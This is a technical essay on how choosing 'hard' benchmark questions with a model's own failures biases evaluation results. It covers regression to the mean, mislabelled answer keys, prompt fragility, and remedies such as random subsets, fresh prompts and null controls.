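The most thorough test of this problem on language models comes from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 pretrained models in turn to select questions, then tested all 18 on every resulting subset. The models included BERT and several of its successors, and the largest had about 1.5 billion parameters.

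Two of the four datasets, SNLI and MNLI, have the same task. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers filtered them with AFLite, but they trained its simple classifiers only on training examples and applied them to separate evaluation questions. In each round, they deleted every evaluation question that at least 75% of 64 classifiers got right. The first round usually removed more than half of the questions.

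They also fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on a small part of the training data to select questions and another on the full training set to take the test. The copy tested on a model's "own" subset therefore had the same pretraining as the copy used to select the questions, but different fine-tuning.

Using a stronger model to choose the questions generally produced a harder subset. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none scored above 45% on the subset chosen with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, perhaps because the models were not yet highly accurate on these tests, so there were fewer easy questions to delete.

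The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets when the selecting model was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak selecting model would then keep questions on which those shortcuts fail, and other weak models would do worse than chance on them.

The ranking of the 18 models depended on which model was used to select the questions, even excluding models tested on their own subsets. Rankings changed most on MNLI and SNLI when the selecting model was strong. On the other two datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

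Models usually fell several places in the rankings on their own subsets. Across 18 models and four datasets, none rose. The few that did not fall were mostly the weakest models, already at or near the bottom.

Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for the unstable rankings. As the selecting model gets stronger, more of the remaining questions are hard for every model, so all scores move towards the level of random guessing and a few answers can decide a model's rank. When strong models selected the questions on MNLI and SNLI, all 18 scores fell between about 35% and 45%, so neighbouring scores were an average of 0.6 points apart. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 40% would extend 3 points on either side. Many ranks would then change by chance, even if the selection favoured no model.

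This probably accounts for much of the general instability, but it does not explain why models fell on their own subsets, since chance alone should also have moved some mid-ranked models up.

The experiment selected questions with AFLite rather than by confidence margin. A margin from one run is noisier than AFLite's averaged score, so selecting by margin could penalise the selecting model more than AFLite did.

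The researchers found similar but weaker evidence in datasets where people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-large was the target in the second and third rounds of one such dataset, ANLI. Most models scored around chance on those rounds, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa-large scored clearly below chance. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because only two of the 18 models had been targets in the datasets they examined. They advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model used to build it.

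### Strong selecting models keep disputed questions

Filtering also changed how much people agreed on the answers. Five people labelled each evaluation question in MNLI and SNLI, and the original builders kept a question only if at least three chose the same label, so the lowest possible agreement is 60%. The table gives the average agreement on the questions left after filtering with some of the models.

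| Selecting model | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (full evaluation set) | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Largest DeBERTa v3 | 73.2% | 73.2% |

On MNLI, the average number of people out of five who agreed on an answer fell from about 4.4 to 3.7. Agreement was about 90% or more on the questions deleted in the first round, whichever model made the selection. A strong model probably answers most clear questions correctly, so the filter deletes them and keeps a larger share of the disputed ones.

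Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining questions were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. If three people chose one label and two chose another, a model that chooses the second label counts as wrong, even though that answer may be reasonable. Low agreement doesn't always mean the question is bad, since people can genuinely disagree about what a sentence implies. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for such questions and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure.

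### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have fully repeated this experiment on current language models. The closest evidence comes from the grammar test by Burkert and colleagues, who screened sentences with a panel of five models, each from a different developer. To estimate the bias, they rescored all the models on sentences that had qualified without relying on a given developer's panel model.

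Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect answers and 0 means answers no better than chance. The best model on the full grammar test scored only 0.36. The table shows how much each developer's models gained relative to the rest when that developer's panel model was not used to select the questions.

| Developer | Panel model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.11 |
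| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.07 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.07 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.01 |

The original selection had therefore lowered the scores of three developers' models, by amounts that matter when the best score is 0.36. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 were not used to choose the sentences, but they also scored lower because a related model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was used.

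Google's and OpenAI's models were hardly affected. Gemini 3 Flash was the strongest panel model on multilingual tasks, and the sentences it got wrong were the ones the others were most likely to get wrong too, so its errors may have been less specific to Google's models. OpenAI's newer models may have little in common with GPT-4o. Both explanations are guesses, but the results show that the penalty on related models can vary widely between model families.

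Selection can also penalize a model without changing which model ranks first. OpenAI discarded some candidate questions for FrontierScience, a science test it released in December 2025, because its internal models had answered them correctly. It therefore expects the test to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still ranked first, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. Its lead might have been larger on questions chosen without OpenAI's models.

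### A hard subset that was barely harder

In *MedPRMBench*, the test of models that check medical reasoning, one model's failures helped to choose a hard subset that other models found only slightly harder. The severity rule described earlier was only the last of four filters used to choose the subset's 700 samples:

1. Each faulty step contained only one type of error.
2. GPT-4o-mini had answered the original medical question incorrectly in all eight attempts.
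3. The planted error did not change the final answer.
4. The sample was among the 700 with the lowest severity scores that met the other conditions.

Nine leading models, none of them GPT-4o-mini, dropped by an average of 1.5 points, but the size of the drop varied. Gemini-3.1-Pro fell most, by 3.5 points, while DeepSeek-R1 fell by 0.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not fall. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 remained in that order, but GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 1.7 points to 0.8.

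The mismatch between tasks may explain much of this. GPT-4o-mini failed to answer the medical questions, but the benchmark tests whether a model can find faults in someone else's reasoning. Also, questions that a small model gets wrong may be easy for much stronger ones. The other three filters were applied at the same time, so the average drop does not isolate the effect of selecting questions that GPT-4o-mini failed.

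There is no clear sign that the subset penalizes models related to GPT-4o-mini either. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 fell by 2.6 and 2.1 points, more than the average drop, but a Google model's score fell the most. The paper describes the subset as a model-dependent stress test and does not claim that it is harder for every model.

### Do models differ mainly on unstable questions?

Rankings can also change when only the prompt configuration changes. Parupudi examined which questions were responsible, using the 12 models and 3,679 questions described earlier. Of the 26 configurations, 24 combined six option orders with four answer formats, and the other two scored the text of each option by likelihood. Parupudi called a question robust for a model if the model answered it correctly under all 26 configurations or incorrectly under all 26, and fragile otherwise.

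Parupudi ranked the models under one reference configuration and compared each with the next one down. One of the 11 neighbouring pairs was tied. In the other 10, an average of 95.7% of the accuracy gap came from questions that were fragile for at least one of the two models.

A gap spread evenly over the whole test would have produced almost the same percentage, because 96% of the questions were fragile for at least one model in a pair. Only 72 to 336 questions, with an average of 154, were robust for both.

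The number of questions behind each gap is better evidence. The ten gaps add up to a net difference of about 1,225 correct answers. If these had been spread evenly across questions, about 53 would have come from questions that were robust for both models, but only 4 did, so the gaps are concentrated on fragile questions. This follows partly from the definition, because two models can differ on a question that is robust for both only if one is right under all 26 configurations and the other is wrong under all 26. Neighbouring models will rarely differ that much.

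A question can be fragile without having a low margin. Average accuracy under the reference configuration was about 75%. The models answered 60% of questions correctly under all six option orders, but only 31% under all three scoring methods (the reference method and the two likelihood methods). Replies that the program could not read also counted as wrong. A model could therefore strongly favour the right option and still have a fragile answer because its reply was marked wrong in one format. Parupudi recorded a margin for every question but did not analyse them, so the study does not show that low-margin questions account for the gaps between models.

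On the full test, four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration, although two of them led only once each, one by a single question and the other by three. The average number of such models rose to 5.1 with 100 questions chosen at random, and to 5.7 with the 100 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. About two-thirds of the increase therefore came from using fewer questions, and an evaluator who keeps only 100 low-margin questions would probably see at least that much of it.

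## Are the questions a model is least sure of really the hard ones?

Some of them are. Others have low margins because the question is faulty, the model has trouble with the answer format, or the particular prompt lowered the model's confidence. The margin alone does not show which cause applies.

In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) give an example of a question that is hard in the ordinary sense. The task is to find z + 6/z for a complex number z that satisfies 12|z|² = 2|z + 2|² + |z² + 1|² + 31. Six of the eight models they tested got it wrong.

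*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) includes a question with a wrong answer key. Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there, and the question is how many he brought. The key gives 9, but the correct answer is 6. The earlier question about whether a puppy has the greatest mass has a format problem, because it is easy with a list of animals and unanswerable without one.

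Bad luck explains another of Bao and colleagues' examples. They asked Qwen3-8B for (x + 2)² when √(x + 2) = 2. It was the only one of the eight models to get this wrong, but it got all seven rewordings right.

Measuring the signed margin again under other prompts removes only chance error. A wrong answer key lowers the margin under every prompt, and a bad format lowers it under every prompt that uses that format, so both affect a question's stable value. A margin can therefore be highly reliable and still be a poor measure of difficulty.

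### Options scored one at a time

When an evaluator scores each option separately on the question about mass, the model is never given two animals together, so it cannot compare them. The evaluator compares the log-probabilities afterwards, but the difference mostly shows which word is the more natural continuation. For example, "puppy" gets the same log-probability whether the other options are a chicken and a lizard, which makes it the right answer, or include a horse, which makes it wrong.

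Borchmann reported that Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 64% with each option scored separately to 93% with all options shown. Errors therefore fell from about 422 to 82. Even if all 82 were among the 422, the model would correctly answer 340 of the questions it had failed, so at least four-fifths of a hard subset made from those failures would be questions the same model can answer.

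Comparison questions probably do not explain the whole rise. Borchmann used GPT-4o to estimate that they make up 31% of ARC-Challenge and 21% of ARC-Easy. Suppose Llama scored at chance on that 31% when it could not see the options and got every one right when it could. The gain would be about 23 points, so the other 6 would have to come from questions that make sense without the options. Perhaps seeing the options also helps the model work out what kind of answer to give.

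The format can even reverse which of two models scores higher. With separate scoring, Borchmann measured 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 47.3% for Qwen 14B. With the options shown, Llama 2 70B scored 79.6% and Qwen 14B scored 86.6%.

Dividing each option's score by its length does not solve the problem, because the model still scores each option without being shown the others. Scoring options separately makes more sense when each one completes a text, as in HellaSwag.

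Written answers can also be marked wrong because of their format. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the grades one testing system had given models' answers. They found a fault in about 30 of the questions, and in 93% of those the fault was in the grading. On one question, the system accepted $7 but marked $7.00 wrong. A subset of questions a model fails would include questions like these too.

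### Does low confidence go with difficulty?

Bao and colleagues tested whether one model's signs of uncertainty match a problem's difficulty. They used 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. Both collections include difficulty ratings derived from people, but Bao and colleagues mainly measured difficulty by the share of other models that got a problem wrong. They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

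A ranking of problems by how many of the eight models failed them agreed only moderately with the human ratings, with correlations of 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC. The next table shows how well several signs of one model's uncertainty matched the other models' failures.

| Sign of uncertainty | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Answers differ between seven rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Long written solution | 0.57 | 0.49 |
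| Answers differ between seven samples from one prompt | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Model rates the problem as difficult | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Small margins between possible next tokens | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The token margin had the lowest correlation of all 14 signals in the study's fullest comparison. Averaging it over the seven rewordings raised the correlations only slightly, to 0.25 and 0.23.

This margin is the gap between the two most probable next tokens, averaged over a whole written solution, so it includes many tokens that have little to do with the answer. The margin used to select multiple-choice questions instead compares answer options. The low correlations are a reason for caution, but they do not show that that margin is equally uninformative.

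Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, tested a measure closer to option margins and compared it with students' performance. They used 451 three-option questions from eight biopsychology exams, each taken by an average of about 268 students. The instructor had never published the questions, so the four models tested had probably not seen them in training.

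For each question, the researchers averaged a model's option probabilities over all six option orders. They then calculated the entropy of these averages, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal, and compared it with how evenly the students' answers were split. The two were only weakly correlated. Because the researchers averaged over every option order, the order of the options is unlikely to be the main reason the correlations were weak.

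The accuracy figures also suggest that the questions hardest for models are not the ones hardest for students. Llama 3 70B scored lowest on questions with two gaps to fill (75%, against 90% overall), while students scored highest on them (75%, against 70% overall). There were only 20 such questions, so this could be due to chance.

For ARC, an evaluator can select questions by human measures of difficulty instead. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) sorted ARC's questions by school grade, an expert's difficulty rating and the kind of thinking required, as well as by a measure based on a model's errors. Language models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures differed considerably, and the researchers note that human and model-based difficulty may not correlate strongly. An evaluator who wants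 science questions that are hard for pupils could start with the eighth-grade questions or those with the top expert rating.

### How a few bad labels fill a hard subset

Widely used benchmarks contain some faulty questions. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision that found about 5% of GSM8K invalid, and *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate of 6.49% for MMLU. A hard subset can contain a much larger share:

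faulty share of subset = faulty share of benchmark × share of faulty questions selected / share of all questions selected

Suppose a benchmark the size of ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, of which 5% (59) are faulty, and half of the faulty ones are among the 10% of questions with the lowest margins. Then 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.10 = 25% of that subset is faulty, or about 29 of 117 questions. If half of the faulty questions were instead among the 5% with the lowest margins, 50% of that smaller subset would be faulty.

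The assumption that half fall in the lowest tenth is invented, but evidence from image recognition suggests it is reasonable. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the same equation to study ImageNet, where people have relabelled all 50,000 validation images. The last column below follows from the equation.

| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels |
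|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| One classifier failed | 25% | 28% | 63% |
| Four classifiers all failed | 10.8% | 41% | 40% |
| 66 classifiers all failed | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

The strictest filter keeps only a fifth of the mislabelled images, but it keeps an even smaller share of the correctly labelled ones, so most of the remaining images are mislabelled. Guo also ranked images by the average probability the 66 classifiers gave to the labelled class, which is closer to selecting by signed margin. Of the images in the lowest 3.8% of that ranking, 58% were mislabelled.

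The method in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) finds probable labelling errors by averaging each example's signed margin over training and flagging the examples with the lowest averages.

Selecting questions with low signed margins tends to pick up wrong answer keys, while selecting those with low unsigned margins tends to pick up ambiguous questions. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.95 and the wrongly keyed answer 0.03. The signed margin is −3.46, so the question ranks near the bottom, but the unsigned margin is +3.46, so selection by unsigned margin would leave it out. An ambiguous question with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 for its two defensible answers has an unsigned margin of only 0.06, so selection by unsigned margin would almost certainly include it.

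In text benchmarks, too, many of the questions that models fail are faulty. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, had 188 questions that all 17 models got wrong, and 75% of those questions lacked the context needed to answer them. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed, including one that refers to a missing figure and one in which the option marked correct is garbled. No clinician has confirmed which of the 107 are faulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of programming tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

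People also disagree more often on questions selected as hard for models, as in the language datasets that Phang and colleagues filtered. Guo examined VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures, each with ten human answers. On 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer, compared with 66% of the questions that six models all failed.

Careful review can prevent wrong labels from building up. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear pictures of single objects. One annotator checked a sample without seeing any model's answers and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images that could be judged, about the same rate as in ImageNet.

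Testing a varied group of models can help reviewers tell wrong answer keys from hard questions. On a hard question, stronger models choose the keyed answer more often than weaker ones, but if the key is wrong they tend to choose it less often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to flag questions in seven benchmarks, based on results from 114 models. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Another language model made most of those judgements, so the percentages are approximate. One model's margin cannot reveal the pattern, because finding it requires comparing weaker and stronger models.

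Errors in the answer key also distort the measured effect of an intervention. If the key is wrong for a quarter of the questions in a subset, a model that answers every question correctly scores 75%. An intervention that changes a correct answer to the wrong one in the key raises the score.

### What a score on the subset measures

A score on the lowest-margin questions measures how well a model does where the baseline is weak, under one format, and it is also affected by any errors in the answer key. To claim that an intervention helps with hard science questions in general, an evaluator needs evidence of difficulty from outside the baseline, such as human ratings or the results of many other models.

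One model's weak spots are the right thing to measure when, for example, a developer wants to repair a model that will always run with the same prompt and answer format. It then doesn't matter whether other models or people find the questions hard, provided the answer keys are correct and the developer allows for regression to the mean. Questions with low signed margins are also good ones for reviewers to check for errors.

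Another use is routing, in which a system passes some questions from a cheap model to a stronger one. The questions the cheap model is least sure of may not be the best ones to pass on, because the stronger model may fail them too. Bao and colleagues sorted 200 E2H-AMC problems into four difficulty groups and compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two smaller models. GPT-5.4 led by 33 points in the hardest group and by 46 points in the next hardest. The exact gaps are doubtful, however. The smaller models scored 0% in the hardest group and 100% in the easiest, which suggests that their answers helped define the groups.

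In a separate test, Bao and colleagues passed on only the questions that the cheap model answered with moderate consistency across prompts. This beat the best alternative rule by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model and how many questions the system was allowed to pass on.

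## How can an evaluator prevent or measure the bias?

The most reliable way to prevent the bias is to choose questions without using the baseline's answers. An evaluator can run the whole benchmark, draw questions at random, have other models or people pick the hard ones, or write a new test. If the evaluator has to use the baseline's answers to choose questions, they can still measure the rebound by testing the baseline again under other prompts and by testing changes that should have no effect.

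### The full benchmark or a random part of it

Running every question removes the selection bias and also shows which right answers an intervention turns wrong. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compares the results of 85,392 agent runs before and after a change to the agents' set-up. The change turned 8.54% of the earlier failures into successes and 5.86% of the earlier successes into failures. Overall success rose by 1.8 points, from 46.7% to 48.5%, but a test on the earlier failures alone would have shown a gain of 8.5 points.

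An evaluator who has tested only the questions a model fails can still report an upper limit on the gain across the full dataset. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* points out that this gain cannot exceed the share of all questions that the intervention corrects. Qwen3-4B fails 14.7% of ARC-Challenge, so a prompt that corrects 30% of those failures can raise the full score by at most 4.4 percentage points, and by less if it also makes any correct answers wrong.

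Easy questions shrink the measured difference between two runs, which is a common reason for avoiding the full benchmark, but they hardly change whether a paired test can detect the difference. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two runs on the same questions, uses only the questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. In the earlier example, an intervention corrects 20 of 1,172 answers and makes 12 correct ones wrong. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time (p = 0.22). Dropping 1,000 questions that both runs answer correctly would raise the gain from 0.7 to 4.7 points, but p would still be 0.22. For this kind of comparison, the main benefit of a harder subset is that it takes less compute.

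A random subset also saves compute. It introduces no bias, but it can be very imprecise. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) tests a method for choosing which eight frames of a long video to give a model. On all 900 questions, the method scored 1.2 points higher than spacing the frames evenly, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +4.1. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the same results. The effect had the opposite sign in 35.8% of them, and the middle 95% of the estimates spanned 10.5 points. Many reversals were likely because the full effect was close to zero, but a reader who saw only one subset would not know the full effect.

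Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This version assumes that repeated sampling adds no noise. With Miller's illustrative value of 1/9 for ω², detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. A set of 293 questions is enough to detect a difference of about 5.5 points, and a set of 117 is enough for about 8.6.

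Sampling past passes and failures in their original proportions can help. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* grouped tasks by whether agents had passed or failed them before and sampled from each group, which cut the median error by 31–51% compared with plain random sampling. Because the sample keeps the original proportions, rebound among the failures should roughly cancel the decline among the passes. Even so, with 5% or 10% of the tasks, the worst error across runs reached 14 points for a typical draw and 35 points for an unlucky one.

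*Correct but Unselectable* used its 256 hash-selected ARC-Challenge questions to test a method that repairs incomplete or badly formatted answers before another model picks one. The researchers fixed the rules, model, sampling settings and scoring in advance, then ran the comparison once. Accuracy rose from 69.92% to 70.70%, a gain of 0.78 points, or two questions. The 95% interval ran from −2.34 to +3.91 points, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.80. The sample was too small to rule out a gain or a loss of 2 points, but the researchers did not have to wonder whether the choice of questions had produced the inconclusive result.

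### Letting other models or people choose

An evaluator can use an outside model to select the hard questions, which keeps the baseline's own chance errors out of the selection. In the earlier example of equally good models, suppose the margins of an unrelated outside model have a correlation of 0.50 with the baseline's. The baseline would then score about 56% on the tenth of questions where the outside model's margins are lowest. A new prompt with no benefit would also score about 56%, provided its margins had the same correlation with the outside model's.

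That condition can fail if, for example, the intervention is fine-tuning on answers written by the outside model and it raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.65. The fine-tuned model's score on the subset would then fall to about 43%, even if its full-benchmark score stayed at 84%. An evaluator should therefore avoid selecting questions with a model that also supplied the training data. Models closely related to the outside model would also be at a disadvantage, and the subset would still have a disproportionate share of questions with wrong answer keys.

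Choosing questions with a panel of models makes the selection depend less on any one model, but the evaluator has to run them all. The evaluator can then check the selection on models outside the panel. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) used this design to choose representative subsets, not hard ones. In each trial, the researchers chose questions using 12 models and tested the choice on six others. With one selection method, the six models' scores on 50 questions had a correlation of 0.934 with their full-benchmark scores.

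An evaluator can select questions using human ratings instead of a model. *Beacon* (2025), a test of whether models prefer flattering answers to well-reasoned ones, has a subset of 75 items chosen partly by how far apart people had scored the two answers. The subset contains 38 subtle cases, 28 moderate ones and only 9 clear ones. However, ratings take people's time, and the questions people find hard may be easy for the baseline. With only 75 items, an evaluator could also detect only differences of about 11 points or more, by Miller's formula and with the same variance as before.

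### Writing a new test

An evaluator can remove the bias by using new questions chosen without reference to the baseline's answers. Schröder's self-training study used a fresh exam of this kind, and most of the first round's apparent gain disappeared. Keeping only the new questions that the baseline gets wrong would reintroduce the bias.

Testing on new questions also guards against a method that fits its development questions too closely. In Lin's early results, a video system beat a baseline that used evenly spaced frames by 4.7 points over three sets of 200 questions (p = 0.0017). Lin had developed the system on one of those sets. Replacing that set with the benchmark's other 700 questions reduced the gain to 1.6 points (p = 0.24).

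Writing and checking the new questions takes the most work. The evaluator has to run both the baseline and the modified model on the new test, because it may be easier or harder than the old one. The evaluator also needs a way to make the questions difficult without using the baseline, such as requiring more steps of reasoning or more specialised knowledge.

### Choosing under some prompts and measuring under others

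Sometimes the aim really is to study the baseline's weak spots, and only the baseline can identify them. The evaluator can then use separate prompt configurations for selection and measurement:

1. List the configurations that would be acceptable for the test, for example eight combinations of instruction wording and option order. Divide them at random into two groups of four.
2. Average each question's signed margin over the first group and keep the lowest tenth.
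3. Run both the baseline and the modified model on those questions under every configuration in the second group.
4. Subtract the baseline's average score from the modified model's.
5. Swap the two groups, repeat the steps and average the two results.

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar rotation to choose prompts. It picks a prompt using all random seeds except one, scores that prompt on the remaining seed, and repeats this for every seed.

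In the worked example, the baseline scored 0% in the run used to select the questions and about 43% under a fresh prompt. An intervention that does nothing also scores about 43%, so its apparent gain of about 43 points disappears when it is compared with the fresh baseline score.

Testing both models under the second group also solves the earlier problem with steering and fine-tuning. Tests of these methods often keep the original prompt, so the modified model shares some of the chance error that lowered the baseline's confidence.

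Averaging over several prompts also makes the subset harder. Four configurations with a reliability of 0.65 each have a combined reliability of 0.88. The tenth of questions with the lowest average would include more that the baseline really finds difficult, and its fresh score would be about 33% instead of 43%. Selecting from ARC-Challenge this way requires 4,688 scored prompts instead of 1,172, which takes little compute for single-letter answers but may take a lot for long solutions.

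Fresh prompts do not remove all of the bias, because the baseline's own quirks, such as gaps in its training data, remain. An intervention can shift these quirks without improving the model overall, making it better on some topics and equally worse on others. If the stable values before and after such a change have a correlation of 0.80, the new margins have a correlation of 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 with the margins used for selection.

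| Run | Full benchmark | Hard subset | Gain over selecting run | Gain over fresh baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, selecting run | 84% | 0% | | |
| Baseline, fresh prompt | 84% | 43% | +43 points | |
| No benefit, stable values unchanged | 84% | 43% | +43 points | 0 |
| No benefit, stable values rearranged | 84% | 54% | +54 points | +11 points |

The 11-point gain in the last row would reappear under other prompts, so the model really is better on those questions. But it has lost as many correct answers on other questions, so the evaluator would be wrong to call it a better model overall.

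### Null controls

A null control is a run with a change that should not help, used to measure any gain that appears anyway. In the last example, a random change that rearranged the stable values as much as the intervention did, without lowering overall accuracy, would also score about 54%, so the intervention would have no lead over it.

In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) show how to build such a control for changes inside a model. They let models either answer a question or give up points to consult an expert. To find which internal states affected the choice, they used activation patching, which copies a state from a run under one condition into a run on the same question under another. They chose where to patch by scanning eight layers at several prompt positions on 128 MMLU-Redux questions, and fixed those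 places before testing them on 512 separate ARC-Challenge questions.

For every patch, they also applied a random perturbation with the same norm, meaning the same overall size. The effect they reported was

(patched result − unmodified result) − (randomly perturbed result − unmodified result)

The researchers measured the unmodified result in the same batch as each intervention, which should reduce the rounding differences that batching can cause. They also replaced a state with itself as a control. In 18 of 36 comparisons, patching either way between the two conditions shifted the margin in the predicted direction. The study did not select hard questions or try to raise accuracy, so it does not measure the bias, but evaluators could copy its design.

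A random perturbation can be too weak or too harmful to serve as a control, even if it has the same norm as the intervention. In the earlier comparison of interventions, a harmless rearrangement and pure noise disturbed the margins equally, but the rearrangement scored 16 points higher on the hard subset because the noise also lowered overall accuracy. The evaluator should check that the margins under the control and under the intervention correlate similarly with the baseline's margins, and report the full-benchmark accuracy of both.

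Other interventions need other controls. To account for the prompt length added by a table of expected scores, You and colleagues tested unrelated text of the same length. This text changed the accuracy of the models' own answers much less than the table did, so length alone did not explain the table's effect. For fine-tuning, the evaluator could train a copy of the model on unrelated data for the same number of steps. Rerunning an untrained copy, as in the audit described earlier, detects noise between runs but not the rearrangement that training causes. Several random controls are better than one, because a single result can be unusually high or low by chance, but each control requires another full evaluation.

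### A precise answer to a biased comparison

A significance test does not remove the bias, as the tiny p-values on Schröder's first exam showed. In the worked example, a harmless new prompt produces 51 gains and no losses on the 117 selected questions, and McNemar's test gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that gains and losses are equally likely, but the selection had already made that hypothesis false.

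The hash-selected ARC-Challenge sample shows the same thing with real answers. Its result was inconclusive, and its p-value and gain of two questions imply that the method corrected 9 answers and broke 7. If the researchers had kept only the 77 questions that the baseline got wrong, the same answers would have shown 9 gains and no losses, a statistically significant rise from 0% to 11.7% (p = 0.004).

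A bootstrap has the same weakness. It draws many new samples from the selected questions, with replacement, and recalculates the gain each time. Each question keeps its unlucky first result, so the baseline scores 0% in every sample. For the worked example, the interval would run from about 35 to 53 points and exclude the true gain of zero. More questions would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

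Miller's methods treat the questions as a random draw from a larger population of possible questions, but a hard subset selected using the baseline is not a random draw. Miller also recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question, which reduces random error when the same questions are easy or hard for both. Because this pairing does not reduce the selection bias, the evaluator should first obtain a fresh baseline score, then average each model's results for each question over the prompts and calculate the interval from the paired differences.

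### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Evaluators who cannot run the baseline again may want to subtract the expected rebound. *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination for Cutoff-Selected Single-Arm Pre-Post Studies* (2026) does this for medical studies that enrol patients above or below a cut-off, using a formula equivalent to the (1 − r) × d derived earlier. In the worked example, the expected rise in the average margin is 1.23 if the reliability is 0.65, but 0.42 if it is 0.88. The correction therefore depends heavily on the reliability, which evaluators cannot estimate from a single baseline run.

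Shrinkage is a related method that moves noisy measurements towards a more stable estimate. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, used it to estimate models' accuracy on topics with few questions. They combined the average score on each topic with a prediction based on the other data:

estimate = w × topic average + (1 − w) × prediction

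The weight w is large when the topic average is reliable and small when it is noisy. On multiple-choice tests, the weighted estimate had a mean squared error about 30% lower than topic averages alone. For single questions, if the prediction is the benchmark's mean margin, w is the reliability r and the estimate reduces to the earlier formula for the expected stable value. Using it on single questions would make unusually hard ones look easier than they are, and it requires an estimate of the noise from repeated measurements.

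Other methods deal with the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of many noisy scores to be too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called SIREN for prompts found by automated search. SIREN fixes a shortlist of prompts and splits a separate set of questions in half, using one half to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to calculate the score. It averages the results over ten such splits. On MMLU-Pro mathematics questions with random search, the winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 3.06 points above the paper's reference value, while SIREN's was 0.01 points below.

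That comparison probably makes SIREN look better than it is. Its default weights are nearly equal. For example, two prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference value uses the same weights, so it is closer to the shortlist's average score than to its best prompt's score. Another method in the study picked the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, without reusing any questions within a split, and still scored 2.25 points above the reference. Most of the 3.06 points may therefore be the difference between a good prompt and an average one.

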